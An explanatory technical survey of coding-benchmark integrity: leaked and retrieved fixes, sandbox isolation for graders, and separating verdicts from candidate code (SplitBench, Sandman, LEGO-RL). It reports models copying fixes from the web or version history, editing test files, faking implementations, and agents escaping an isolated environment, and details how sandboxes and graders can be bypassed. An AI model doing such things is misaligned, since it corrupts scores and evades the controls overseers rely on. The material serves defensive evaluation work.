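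In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) revealed each issue piece by piece while people judged such recall. Every model tested showed knowledge that was not in the prompt on more than 65% of the tasks, and recalled parts of the fix or its tests on more than 18%.

A model may recall a fix that it could also have worked out, so recall does not show how much a score is inflated. To estimate that, Chen and colleagues disguised the projects by rewording the issues, renaming files and functions, reordering definitions and rewriting code near the bug, without changing what the programs did. Django's `QuerySet`, for example, might become `LedgerSuite`. Scores fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points across four models. Renaming lowered scores the most for the three models on which they tested each change separately.

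Part of that fall may reflect legitimate knowledge, since a programmer who knows Django well would also work more slowly if somebody renamed everything in it. Chen and colleagues tried to rule out the possibility that the disguise simply makes tasks harder. They repeated the test on 110 tasks newer than the model GPT-5.4-mini, which scored 17.27% with and without the disguise. But that score is only 19 solved tasks. A fall in the same proportion as on SWE-bench Verified would have been four or five tasks, and random variation could easily mask a difference that small.

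Wu and colleagues instead removed the tasks whose fixes a model had probably seen, then recalculated the scores of leading systems on tasks of medium difficulty. Most scores fell by more than 20% of their original value. The drop shrank from 40% for 2023 systems to 5% for 2025 systems, which Wu and colleagues attribute to better generalization. But most of the remaining tasks are ones whose fixes the developers later rewrote or removed, and these may be harder for other reasons.

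The 5% figure is compatible with the results from disguised projects. Removing tasks excludes only specific fixes that were in the model's training data, while disguising a project also obscures the rest of the project, which the model was trained on too.

Some researchers instead look for memorization by comparing passing programs with the original fixes. *DDBench* (2026), a benchmark of bugs in distributed systems, found that 44 of 204 passing programs shared no line with the original fix, and reported no strong evidence of memorization. This method can wrongly suggest memorization when a short fix has only one sensible form, which a model could find without having seen it. It can also miss memorization when a model remembers the idea behind a fix but writes it differently.

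### Fixes found during the task

A model that does not remember the fix may be able to look it up. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, measured this in Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, which Plushcap (2026) dates to 25 June 2026. An AI auditor read 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro without being told which had passed, and concluded that 63% of the successful attempts had retrieved the fix. In 57% of all attempts, the model found the accepted change or the repaired file on the web and copied it almost word for word. In 9%, it found the fix in the project's version history, which the task's files still contained.

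In one task from a different benchmark, the model tried to reproduce a bug in the program jq. The installed copy already included the fix, so it worked correctly. The model inferred that somebody had already solved the problem and went looking for the solution.

Cursor then removed the history and blocked most internet access. Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. Opus 4.8 had originally passed about 637 tasks and retrieved the fix in about 400 of them (63%), but it passed only about 103 fewer tasks after the change. If access made no difference to the other tasks, it could still solve roughly three-quarters of those 400 without looking up the answer. Dan and colleagues saw something similar with a model that had copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 solved tasks. With GitHub blocked, it still passed 237 of them. In both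 experiments, the model may have memorized some of the fixes it could no longer download.

How often models look up fixes depends on the model and the setup. Jain found a gap of less than one point for the older Opus 4.6 and concluded that newer models look up fixes far more often. But when Dan and colleagues left the network open for the still newer Opus 5, only 32 of 642 attempts contacted a site that hosts code. Prompts may explain some of the difference, since Cursor saw more lookups when it told the model to work without stopping.

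VentureBeat reports that about a quarter of Opus 4.6's passes in Datacurve's sample involved reading the fix from the version history. This also seems inconsistent with Cursor's results, but both could be right if the model could have solved most of those tasks anyway. A small change in score is therefore poor evidence that a model did not look up answers.

### Choosing the best of many scores

A test suite can lose value even if no model ever sees the tests or the fixes. Developers often compare versions of a model on the same benchmark. Cognition's *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update*, for example, compares an unfinished version of the company's coding model with the previous model on SWE-Bench Pro.

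Suppose a developer has 20 versions that are equally good, each with an independent 50% chance of passing each of 731 tasks. The standard deviation of a score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{731}} \approx 1.85 \text{ percentage points}$$

The highest of 20 such scores will on average be about 1.87 standard deviations, or 3.5 points, above the mean, so a developer who reports the best version will announce about 53.5% for a model whose true rate is 50%. Testing the chosen version once on fresh tasks would remove this bias. SWE-Bench Pro kept part of its benchmark private to allow a later check for overfitting to the public part.

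### When remembering beats solving

Over-strict tests and leaked fixes distort scores more together than separately. Two models may both understand the pylint issue and write correct programs. If one has seen the original fix and calls its function `get_annotation`, the name the tests require, it passes and the other fails, so the difference in their scores reflects exposure to the fix.

OpenAI found signs of this in GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks that the auditors had judged almost impossible. The hidden tests for one task require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description does not clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning included a note that Django had perhaps added `edit_only` around version 4.1 or 4.2, and Django did add it in 4.1.

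The scores on SWE-Bench Pro suggest the same thing. If the agent-assisted review was right, 72.6% of the tasks were sound and another 4.1% were broken mainly because their tests were lenient. A model that passed all of these and nothing else would score 76.7%, but the best reported score was 80.3%. The model with that score must therefore have passed at least 26 tasks whose tests or instructions should have made a correct solution fail. Some of these passes may be lucky guesses, since broken tasks are not always impossible, but remembered or retrieved fixes would produce the same pattern.

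A solution copied from the original code can even pass tests that a correct one fails. In flipt, a tool for switching software features on and off, the developers wrote an "is not one of" operator that behaved like "is one of". They later corrected it, but SWE-Bench Pro took its tests from the faulty version. For the value 3 and the list 5, 3.14159, 4, the right answer is "true" but the tests expect "false", so they would reject a correct program and accept one with the original bug.

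### Private tasks, recent tasks and restricted networks

Benchmark designers have three main defences against leaked answers, and each leaves some of the problems above in place.

| Defence | Remembered fixes | Fixes found during the task | Repeated selection | Over-strict tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private tasks | Prevented while the tasks stay private | Prevented if the files contain no later history | Reduced if developers get few scores | Unaffected |
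| Recent tasks | Prevented for models trained earlier | Unaffected | Reduced if new tasks keep replacing old ones | Unaffected |
| Restricted network and no later history | Unaffected | Mostly prevented | Unaffected | Unaffected |

The evidence for restricting access is the most direct, because both Cursor and Dan and colleagues compared results for the same model on the same tasks. Independent evaluators now routinely restrict access. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes a setup with no network access and no history after the date of the issue, and CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes hiding the history and blocking GitHub's addresses. CAIS warns that more capable models may find other routes to the answers.

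The best evidence on recent tasks is Chen and colleagues' comparison, which has 19 solved tasks. Samples this small are typical of the method, because only issues that appeared after a model's training are safe from leakage. A score of 17% on 110 tasks has a margin of error of about 7 points either way. Each new model also makes some tasks unusable, because they appeared before its training ended.

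Cursor builds CursorBench from private code, so neither the fixes nor the tests are on the web, but outsiders cannot check whether the tests are fair. DeepSWE, Datacurve's benchmark, has 113 newly written tasks. Datacurve's judge found that the tests wrongly rejected 1.1% of attempts and wrongly accepted 0.3%, far below the rates for SWE-Bench Pro. This suggests that tests written for grading can avoid many of the faults of tests written for one patch, though Datacurve was judging its own work. Datacurve has also published the tasks, so later models may train on them.

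Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 39% on SWE-Bench Pro and zero on DeepSWE. The gap is weak evidence of contamination, because DeepSWE's reference solutions add about five and a half times as much code as SWE-Bench Pro's, and its tasks may be harder.

Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro V2, which repairs the instructions and limits network access to the model. The repairs make it unlikely that many correct programs still fail, and the closed network rules out most copying during the task. But the fixes that solve the tasks were public before the company trained the model, and Dan and colleagues acknowledge that their controls don't address memorization.

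## Isolating the code that is being graded

Closing the network, as the evaluators of SWE-Bench Pro did, is only part of what a sandbox has to do. A grader runs code that nobody has read, so the sandbox has to protect the host computer and every system the host can reach. It also has to keep one candidate from affecting the grading of another and ensure that the same program gets the same verdict on every run.

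Even a correct program can get different verdicts in different sandboxes. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) graded the reference solutions of all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified under different sandbox settings. Fifteen passed under some settings and failed under others. Eleven depended on internet access, and the other four on how much of the processor the tests could use.

### One grading job from start to finish

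Sandman is a service that Amazon uses to run sandboxes for training coding models. It runs on Kubernetes, software that starts and manages containers on a cluster of computers. A container is a group of processes that Linux separates from the rest of the machine. A typical grading job has these steps:

1. The trainer names an image, a package that contains the project, its dependencies and the parts of the operating system they need. It identifies the image by a digest, a code computed from the contents, because a name like "latest" could refer to a different image next week.
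2. Sandman asks Kubernetes for a new container with that image, separate from the one in which the model wrote its patch. The container usually gets two virtual processors and 8 GiB of memory.
3. Start-up programs install network rules that the candidate's code cannot change.
4. A probe inside the container compares eight settings with the declared ones, including the memory limit, the time limit, the user account and the time zone.
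5. The grader restores the official tests, applies the patch and runs the suite for up to 30 minutes.
6. The trainer turns the results into a reward. A failed test scores zero. If the trainer recognizes a fault in the infrastructure, it retries, and if it still gets no verdict, it draws a new sample.
7. Sandman deletes the container, repeating the request until Kubernetes confirms it.

A caller may stop waiting for a container while Kubernetes is still creating it, and the container then starts anyway. In one stress test of an earlier design, 5,904 such containers stayed until the whole job ended. Sandman now tracks each request until its container is gone.

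Sandman uses a fresh container for each grading by default, because cleaning a used one is unreliable. The usual Git commands restore the project's files but not installed packages, home directories or running processes. Yan and colleagues tested cleaning with 787 gradings, some of which followed a candidate that had left harmful changes behind. With only the Git commands, 64 gradings gave the wrong result. None did when Sandman also compared the environment with a recorded baseline and repaired or discarded the environment. The baseline does not cover everything, so this comparison could still miss harmful changes.

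Before training, the team also grades each task's reference solution and an empty patch. The empty patch passes on two Django tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

### The layers inside Linux

The Linux kernel, unrelated to the proof kernels in earlier sections, is the part of the operating system that controls the hardware. Programs make system calls to it to open files, start processes or send data. A container combines several restrictions that the Linux kernel enforces.

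The oldest form of isolation is the user account. An unprivileged user cannot change system files or stop other users' processes, while the administrator account, root, can do almost anything. The sample configuration in *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) runs sandboxed code without root. The choice of account can also affect verdicts, since Yan and colleagues saw patches whose results depended on it.

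Namespaces give a group of processes its own view of the system, with a separate process list, file tree and network connections. A candidate cannot stop another candidate's process if that process is not in its process list. A user namespace makes the root account inside the container an ordinary account outside it.

Linux control groups limit how much processor time and memory a group of processes can use and how many processes it can start. If a program keeps adding numbers to a list until it reaches the memory limit, Linux stops it before it can crash the other jobs on the machine.

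A system-call filter (seccomp in Linux) blocks requests to the kernel that a program should not need. For example, a square-root function never has to load a driver. Each blocked call removes one way to reach a bug in the kernel, but a filter that blocks too much will make legitimate programs fail.

File-access rules limit which files a process may read or write, even if its user account would allow more. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a sandbox platform at the AI company DeepSeek that uses AppArmor, a Linux feature, to apply such rules even to processes that run as root inside the sandbox. Landlock, another Linux feature, lets an ordinary process restrict itself and every process it starts, without an administrator's help. Comparator, the Lean grader described earlier, uses landrun for its sandbox, a command-line tool that applies Landlock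 rules. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) classes landrun among the tools that share the host's kernel, so a bug in that kernel could defeat its rules.

Real systems often leave some of these layers out. Podala Narasimha's sample configuration combines a non-root user, a system-call filter and a read-only file system, but the paper reports no measurements of how well it works. Sandman has run millions of jobs with root accounts and no system-call filter, user namespaces or read-only file system. Yan and colleagues do not claim that Sandman would stop a malicious program on the same machine.

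### Containers, gVisor and microVMs

All the restrictions above depend on the host's Linux kernel, which ordinary containers share. A serious bug in that kernel could let a candidate escape. Two kinds of software add another barrier.

gVisor is a program that does much of an operating-system kernel's work but runs as an ordinary process. It answers the candidate's system calls itself and makes a smaller range of requests to the host. Podala Narasimha notes that this slows down programs that make many system calls. A build that opens thousands of small files would therefore suffer more than a program that mostly does arithmetic.

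A microVM is a small virtual machine with its own stripped-down Linux kernel. To reach the host, a candidate would have to break out of the software that runs the virtual machine. Amazon's Lambda cloud service uses Firecracker, which is software of this kind. Kata Containers puts each Kubernetes pod, a group of one or more containers, in a lightweight virtual machine.

| | Ordinary container | gVisor | MicroVM |
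|---|---|---|---|
| What the candidate shares with the host | The Linux kernel | The Linux kernel, mostly through gVisor | The hardware and the virtual-machine software |
| Median creation time | 1.45 to 2.46 seconds in three Kubernetes systems | — | 0.08 seconds to restore a small snapshot |
| Running cost | Lowest; at least 3,200 fit on one DeepSeek server | Slower system calls | More memory; at least 800 fit on one DeepSeek server |
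| What it can break | Tasks that need their own kernel or a different operating system | Programs that need features gVisor only partly supports | Some storage arrangements; cloud servers without nested virtualization |

Yan and colleagues, who measured the creation times, did not test gVisor. Their figures do not show that microVMs start 20 times faster than containers, because the microVM system, CubeSandbox, restored a saved copy of a machine instead of starting one from scratch, and that machine had half the memory of the containers. The container times also include work by Kubernetes, and Sandman waits a second after a container starts before checking whether it is ready. Huang and colleagues, who run both types, describe microVMs as slower to start.

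CubeSandbox was also less reliable in this test. Of 603 first commands, 123 needed a retry, and in one burst of 10,000 requests only 7,740 sandboxes worked. The setup may have caused some of these problems, because Yan and colleagues had to run the microVMs inside other virtual machines and turn off a readiness check that failed on their cluster.

MicroVMs use more memory partly because the host and the virtual machine can each keep a copy of the same file. DeepSeek's engineers made all the microVMs on a server share one copy. In a test on real training work, peak memory use fell by 40.2%, but peak processor use rose from 26.5% to 41.4%.

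They also had to change how microVMs store files. Their containers build a file system by stacking read-only layers under a writable one. Docker, a widely used container program, normally does the same, and its standard storage driver cannot store its data on top of such a stack. A task that starts Docker inside a microVM therefore needs a separate, ordinary disk.

DeepSeek uses ordinary containers for most repository tasks, microVMs for security tasks, and full virtual machines for Android and graphics tasks. Short contest-style programs run in containers that the platform prepares in advance and reuses, with only "best-effort" cleanup between uses. This saves start-up time but isolates the programs from one another less thoroughly.

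DeepSeek also runs its containers inside a larger virtual machine, which puts an extra barrier between the host and a candidate that escapes its container. The containers in that virtual machine still share a kernel, however. Amazon's Sandman uses containers without this extra barrier. According to Yan and colleagues, microVMs on Amazon's cloud need either a whole physical server or nested virtualization, and gVisor only partly supports the packet filter behind Sandman's network rules.

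### Network rules, package mirrors and secrets

The safest network policy for grading is to put every dependency in the image and block all outgoing traffic. The eleven reference solutions that failed without internet access show that some tasks don't work under this policy. A benchmark's maintainers can repair or remove these tasks, or allow the connections they need.

The model may need to install packages while it is still working. On DeepSeek's platform, each task has its own network permissions, and a filter checks the address, port and protocol of every connection. One task might have access to PyPI, the main collection of Python packages, but not to npm, its JavaScript counterpart. The permissions can change as the task moves from one stage to the next. Podala Narasimha recommends rules based on domain names instead of IP addresses, because the IP addresses of outside services change.

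A package mirror, a local copy of a package collection, lets sandboxes install software without wider internet access. Huang and colleagues run several copies of such services because an outage can make agents fail tasks, which would corrupt the rewards. A mirror can also leak answers. If a task is to fix an old version of Django and the mirror offers the latest one, the agent can download the fix. A mirror for grading should therefore offer only versions that existed when the issue was reported.

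Blocking a sandbox's outgoing traffic does not block incoming traffic. Yan and colleagues found that an unrelated container on the cluster could run commands in their sandboxes, including sandboxes with no outgoing access. Anyone able to run commands in a grading container could have changed its files and the reward. Each sandbox now requires its own secret token with every command, and a second set of network rules limits which machines can connect. With both sets of network rules, the median time to create a sandbox rose from 2.2 to 3.7 seconds.

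A label that forbids network traffic works only if the matching network rules are installed. In another check, six containers with a label meaning "no outgoing traffic" all reached the internet, because they came from the standard version of the software and only a modified version installed the rules. Sandman now refuses to apply the label unless it also installs the rules.

Some secrets should be kept out of a candidate's reach. Cloud servers can usually get passwords for other services from an internal address called the metadata service. In two of Sandman's four training campaigns, sandboxes could obtain the tokens needed to query this service. Yan and colleagues deliberately did not test whether the sandboxes could also get passwords, and the outgoing network rules now block the address. Sandman also gives its containers no Kubernetes credentials. AI agents build many of DeepSeek's task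 environments, so the company uses separate accounts for building and solving, and deletes leftover files in case they contain reference answers.

### How limits change scores

A memory or time limit can change a benchmark score even if the model and tests stay the same. For *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), Anthropic ran one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, with six resource allocations. The strictest gave each container the benchmark's recommended memory and processor time and stopped it as soon as it used more. The most generous had no cap.

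The score was 6 percentage points higher without a cap. Two effects contributed. Under the strictest setting, 5.8% of attempts failed because of infrastructure errors, often when the system killed a container after a brief spike in memory use. Tripling the allowance reduced this to 2.1% but barely changed the score, because most of the attempts that crashed would have failed anyway.

When the cap was raised from three times the recommended resources to no cap at all, the score rose by almost 4 points, while errors fell by only 1.6. The extra memory made more solutions possible. In one statistics task, some models begin by installing a large set of data-science packages, which exhausts a small container's memory before they have written any code. Others write the mathematics themselves and need much less memory. A tight limit therefore favors programs that use little memory, and raising it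 gives credit for more ways of solving the problem.

Anthropic recommends setting the guaranteed memory separately from the limit that triggers a kill, with a gap large enough to absorb brief spikes but small enough that scores at the two levels are about the same. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, an upper limit of three times the recommended resources met this condition.

In a test of 227 SWE-bench problems with ten attempts at each, five times the usual memory raised the score by only 1.54 points. Chance could produce a gap of about a point in a sample that size, although the score did rise with each increase in memory. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks and found that a model's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which single run they counted. Averaging more runs reduces that variation but not the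 effect of a memory limit, which pushes every run in the same direction.

The effect can be much larger for individual tasks. Yan and colleagues found 22 tasks in SWE-Gym, a collection of training tasks, whose reference solutions ran out of memory at 8 GiB but passed at 16 GiB. They also traced some false rejects to time limits. One grader specified no limit, so the default of 300 seconds cut off slow test runs. Raising the limit to 1,800 seconds made the reference solutions pass again. In a set of 280 tasks, nine got no verdict because downloading the image used too much of the 120 seconds allowed for starting the container.

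Whether a program meets a limit in seconds also depends on how busy the machine is. Huang and colleagues found that other work on the same processor cores could increase the response time of time-sensitive tasks by 45.2%. Giving those tasks priority and keeping unrelated work off their cores reduced the increase to 17.3%. Even then, a program close to its time limit could fail because the machine is busy.

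Some evaluators leave out tasks that their sandbox cannot run. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks for its o3 and o4-mini models because of infrastructure problems. A score of 70% on 477 tasks could correspond to a score from 66.8% to 71.4% on all 500, depending on how many of the other 23 the model would have solved.

### Sandboxes by the million

Reinforcement learning multiplies this work, because the model makes many attempts at each task and most attempts need one sandbox for the model and another for grading. Between 3 and 17 October 2026, Sandman created 3.13 million sandboxes for 122 training runs. DeepSeek's platform creates about that many sandboxes in a day on one group of roughly 160 servers, and has had more than 380,000 running at once. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), training that model required millions of sandboxes at the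 same time.

Requests for sandboxes come in bursts. One of Amazon's training campaigns averaged 1.8 new sandboxes per second but reached 132 in one second when two runs started together. In a test with 10,000 simultaneous requests, Sandman had half the sandboxes ready after 116 seconds and all of them after 308. A tuned version of agent-sandbox, an open-source alternative, took 547 seconds to deliver all 10,000. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that they spent more effort tuning their own system and ran most configurations only once.

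Once a sandbox is running, the delay for each command matters too, because a model may issue dozens in one attempt. A command that does nothing took a median of 2.0 milliseconds with Sandman, 14.3 with agent-sandbox, and 203.5 with OpenSandbox, another open-source system.

Most of the recorded failures came from services that all the sandboxes shared. In three of the four campaigns, between 91.2% and 99.7% of attempts avoided a sandbox failure. In the worst of the three, nearly all the failures occurred when Kubernetes could not reach the programs that approve new containers. In the fourth campaign, only 69.5% of attempts got a sandbox. Twelve of its 39 runs hit similar outages and kept retrying, while in the other 27, 99.7% of attempts got a sandbox. If a trainer counted such failures as wrong answers, each one could become a false reject.

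The version of Sandman used in these campaigns could also report a failed command as successful if the message with its exit status arrived in two pieces. The records do not show how often this happened.

Starting sandboxes in advance reduces the wait but leaves machines idle. In three pairs of training runs, it cut the typical wait for a grading sandbox from 6.2 seconds to 0.12 but reserved 2.46 times as much processor time. It did not clearly speed up training after the first step. DeepSeek's platform saves time by fetching each part of an image when a program first reads it, because sandboxes in DeepSeek's sample used only 4% to 13% of an image's data. A test with 8,192 containers finished in about 35 minutes with this method, compared with more than an hour when each server had to download complete images first.

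### Several layers and an outside record

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of an isolated environment that had passed its tests, on their way to Hugging Face's systems. A grader should therefore assume that any one barrier can fail and put others behind it. These barriers add more protection if they do not all depend on the same component. Namespaces, system-call filters and Landlock can all fail together if the Linux kernel has a serious bug, but a virtual machine, or a network filter on a different computer, may still work.

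Monitoring also has to run outside the sandbox, because a candidate that takes control of a sandbox can change any records inside it. The monitor should record what each sandbox connects to and who sends commands to it, and someone should regularly test that forbidden connections fail. Sandman's command service kept no log of requests, so when Yan and colleagues discovered that other containers could run commands in their sandboxes, they could not tell whether any had done so during earlier training.

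## Keeping the verdict out of the candidate's reach

Even if a sandbox fully protects the host, the grade can be false. Many benchmarks run the tests in the environment where the AI agent did its work, and the candidate's code runs there with the same privileges as the tests. According to the documentation of Harbor, a framework for running agent benchmarks, a task's test script writes the score to a file inside the environment. If the candidate can also write to that file, it can give itself a passing score without escaping the sandbox.

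The table shows what a candidate can read and write in that arrangement, and what changes if a separate process judges its outputs.

| | Tests run in the agent's environment | A separate process judges the outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate's own files | Read and write | Read and write, in a copy |
| Hidden tests | Read and write, once the grader has copied them in | Read the inputs only |
| Test tools | Read and write | Read and write, in a disposable copy whose reports don't count |
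| Expected answers | Read | No access |
| Recorded verdict | Write | No access |

NIST, the US standards agency, lists several evaluators' reports of models that changed tests or scoring code, or obtained the answers that the grader checks against. It counts a solution as cheating if it violates the evaluator's intent, even if the prompt contained no rule against it. *LEGO-RL* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for training coding agents and reports that, before defences were added, the agents edited test files at rates between 2.4% and 19.4%. Some of these edits may have been innocent, since programmers routinely update tests when they change a program, but an edited test makes the grade unreliable either way.

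### Separating the work, the tests and the verdict

Privilege separation is a principle of computer security by which each part of a system gets only the access it needs. Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Grades the Agent?*, apply it to coding benchmarks with a framework called SplitBench. Comparator, the Lean grader, does something similar for proofs when it exports the candidate's proof and judges the exported copy. For a program, the procedure has five steps:

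1. **The agent works in its own environment.** This contains the public instructions but no hidden tests or expected answers, so the agent cannot read or change them. The agent can still write and run its own tests. The cost is a second environment for grading.
2. **The grader copies out only the declared output files.** It first stops the agent's environment, so background processes and altered system tools stay behind. So does any software that the agent installed elsewhere, and a correct program that needs it will fail. Large outputs also take time and space to copy. Training software from the company Prime Intellect copies at most 32 MiB by default, which is too little for many trained models or virtual-machine disks.
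3. **The grader puts these files into a clean environment with the original tests and tools.** An agent that rewrote the tests to suit its own program gains nothing. SplitBench also starts a new copy of the environment for each test or group of tests, so one test cannot leave anything behind for the next. This costs start-up time. In Du and colleagues' training runs, preparing a sandbox took an average of 21.6 seconds out of 920 for a whole attempt, so a second sandbox of the same kind would add a little over 2%.
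4. **The candidate runs as a less privileged process, without network access.** It then has a harder time altering the test tools and cannot send the test inputs to anyone. Tasks that need administrator rights won't work this way, but they seem to be a minority. METR's *hardening high risk evals* describes a strict mode that removes extra privileges from containers, and most of METR's tasks run in it unchanged.
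5. **A separate process judges the outputs and records the verdict.** An ordinary test such as `assert isqrt(4503599761588224) == 67108864` contains both the input and the answer. SplitBench splits them. A small program called an adapter runs the candidate on the input and returns the output, and the judge, outside that environment, compares the output with 67108864. A false report that all tests passed has no effect, because the judge looks only at the returned value.

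That value can't be trusted either, so SplitBench limits its size and format, and stops the judge if it uses too much time or memory. Splitting the tests also takes programming work. For one DeepSWE task with 12 tests, the adapter and the judge came to 560 lines of code. Some tasks need less because the answer is a data file that the judge can read without running anything.

A clean environment without a separate judge gives much less protection. Houlamy and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers moved the tests for Terminal-Bench tasks to a clean container and repeatedly strengthened them. The candidate's code still ran where the tests decided the verdict, and the strongest attacker that could read the grading code succeeded in 63% of its attempts.

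### Two benchmarks converted to SplitBench

Houlamy and colleagues tried to convert all 202 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and DeepSWE, and succeeded with 180. One Claude Opus 5.5 agent rewrote each task's grading, and a second looked for ways to break it. The second agent found something to fix in 173 of the 180 tasks, including at least one security problem in 67. The median cost was about $10 per task.

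A converted task should give the same verdicts as the original. To check this, the team had Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT 6.1 Sol attempt the tasks, then ran both graders on the same files. The verdicts agreed in 1,356 of 1,374 comparisons (98.7%). Of the 18 disagreements, five occurred because the original grader counted crashed tests as passed, and twelve because the agent had changed the test files or added tests that did not compile, which affected only the original grader. The last came from a program whose result depended on timing. The comparison excludes seven attempts that SplitBench did not grade because of an error in two conversions. Counting them as disagreements would lower the rate to 98.2%.

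The converting agents also wrote 429 attacks, candidates that try to pass by tampering with the grading. The original graders accepted 230 of them and SplitBench accepted none. SplitBench's result is weak evidence, because the team admitted a conversion to the study only if it rejected all the attacks written for it.

A later experiment was a better test. The team told Claude Opus 5.5 to get a pass on each task without solving it. In half of the 360 attempts, the model had only a description of SplitBench. In the other half it also had the grading code, though not the expected answers. The model's own safeguards stopped 53 attempts. The rest ended as follows:

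| | Description only | Grading code as well |
|---|---|---|
| Completed attempts | 139 | 168 |
| Rejected | 117 (84%) | 126 (75%) |
| Passed because the original tests were weak | 14 | 33 |
| Passed using only public answers | 7 | 5 |
| Passed with a faked implementation | 0 | 3 |
| Passed because of a conversion error | 1 | 1 |
| Passed through a flaw in SplitBench | 0 | 0 |

Most of the passes would have worked in any environment. One task asks for the number of tokens in a dataset, and its test checks only that the right number appears somewhere in the answer file, so a file containing every number below ten million passed. A conversion keeps the original tests, so at least 34 of the 180 tasks can still be passed without being solved.

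The faked implementations were possible because the judge checks only the candidate's outputs, not how the candidate produced them. In one task, the candidate was supposed to add rolling statistics to a software library, but it forwarded the tests' calls to another library that already had those functions.

The experiment found no flaw in SplitBench itself, but the attacker had only one attempt per task at each level of knowledge and was told not to attack the container or the network controls. Even if the 307 attempts were independent, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 1%. SplitBench also has a known gap, because in 87 of the 112 converted DeepSWE tasks it still relies on the test runner's own report for tests of existing behaviour, which number in the thousands and were impractical to convert. In those tasks, a candidate must return the right values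 for the new feature, but it could hide damage to the rest of the project.

The team ran the same attacker against the original graders 360 times. The safeguards intervened in 264 of those attempts, so the 96 that finished are not a representative sample. In 71 of the 96, the attacker passed without solving the task. SplitBench rejected 55 of those 71 when it graded the same files.

### Tasks that resist separation

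Of the 22 tasks that did not convert, 14, all from Terminal-Bench, conflicted with SplitBench's design. Five needed special privileges or access to system files. In three, the required result was a running process, such as a server, and in two, the results were in places that the list of output files could not cover. The other four set a speed target, which SplitBench can't check because the candidate controls the environment where its program runs.

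The hardest case is a task whose answer is the state of a whole machine. Copying files misses running processes and open connections, and it can lose details such as file ownership. A benchmark can instead ask for a copy of the entire disk and start it as a virtual machine. Terminal-Bench 3.0 accepts virtual-machine images and database snapshots as outputs. But a disk image also restores every tool the agent changed, so a grader that runs its tests inside the restored machine loses much of the benefit of a clean environment. Examining the machine from outside, for example by sending requests to its server, is safer, although some properties are hard to observe that way.

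### Changes in Harbor and Terminal-Bench

In May, Harbor (2026) introduced an optional separate sandbox for tests. The task's author lists the files to copy from the agent's environment, and the tests have access to nothing else from it. Authors can also install the tests' dependencies in advance, so that a failed download does not cause grading to fail.

Terminal-Bench 2.0 ran its tests in the agent's container, but version 3.0 copies files from that container into a separate one, runs the tests there, and saves the copies. If the maintainers later fix a faulty test, they can regrade old attempts without running the models again. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in the instructions, environments or tests of 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Repairing them raised scores by up to 12 percentage points, though the ranking of 19 agents barely changed.

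Since version 4.0, Terminal-Bench's version numbers have indicated whether old results are still valid. If the first number changes, users must rerun the agents because the tasks or the agents' environments have changed. If the second changes, users only need to regrade the saved files, and if the third changes, the old results remain valid. The current instructions refer to version 4.1.0, so results from 4.0 should only need regrading.

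In October 2026, Harbor added a tool called the Rewardkit Worker, which runs submitted code as an unprivileged user inside the test container. Terminal-Bench began adopting it in November. Houlamy and colleagues point out that the expected answers stay in that container, behind file permissions, and that each task's author decides whether to use the tool. SplitBench keeps the answers outside the test container, but it runs on ordinary Docker containers, so a serious bug in the host's Linux kernel could defeat it as well.

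None of these barriers restrains someone who runs the benchmark on their own computers and submits the score. Terminal-Bench's *leaderboard integrity update* reports that one submitted agent contained encrypted solutions. Another team uploaded the hidden tests with its agent, which the team said was an accident. Terminal-Bench responded by requiring a full record of every passing attempt. An AI judge reads the records, and an attempt that exploited a loophole scores zero, although submitters can challenge the decision. Houlamy and colleagues think such a judge should advise a person rather than change verdicts automatically, because the agent writes much of the record and could mislead the judge.

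### Reward integrity in LEGO-RL

LEGO-RL, Du and colleagues' system, grades the agent's work in the sandbox where the agent produced it, and blocks particular kinds of interference. It withholds the tests until the agent has finished and reverses any changes to test files. It also hides the project's version history while the agent works, and restricts network access with a firewall that the agent cannot change. Du and colleagues designed these defences in response to faults they had seen in their own runs, and do not claim that the defences would stop other strategies.

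Some faults came from the task setup rather than the agent. In about 2.5% of the tasks the team inspected, the grader itself applied the reference solution, so the reward did not depend on the candidate's work. Other graders needed internet access, and some projects had not built completely. LEGO-RL now packages everything the tests need and reports a failed build as a setup error instead of a score of zero. Packaging the test tools raised the median grading time from 2.7 to 3.8 seconds, but the team kept it because it makes verdicts reproducible.

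### Submissions with a known verdict

An evaluator can find many of these faults by grading submissions whose correct verdict is already known.

| Submission | Correct verdict | What a wrong verdict would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Empty solution | Reject | The grader passes everything, perhaps because it applies the reference solution itself |
| Reference solution | Accept | A dependency is missing, or a test is broken |
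| Known wrong program | Reject | The tests miss the program's fault |
| Program that tampers with grading | Reject | The grader trusts something that the candidate can change |

The first two controls can miss a gap in the tests. An empty function fails the six square-root tests from the first section and Python's exact algorithm passes them, as each should. Only the known wrong program, `int(math.sqrt(n))`, shows that a test is missing, because it also passes.

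Houlamy and colleagues used all four controls on every conversion. Snorkel AI, a company that supports Terminal-Bench, describes a similar review. Whenever someone changes a task, automated tests check whether it meets two requirements: the reference solution must score 1, and doing nothing must score 0. Before reviewers approve a task, they also run agents explicitly told to cheat. Evaluators should repeat the controls even if nobody edits the task, since Buchanan and colleagues found that environments change when outside software does.

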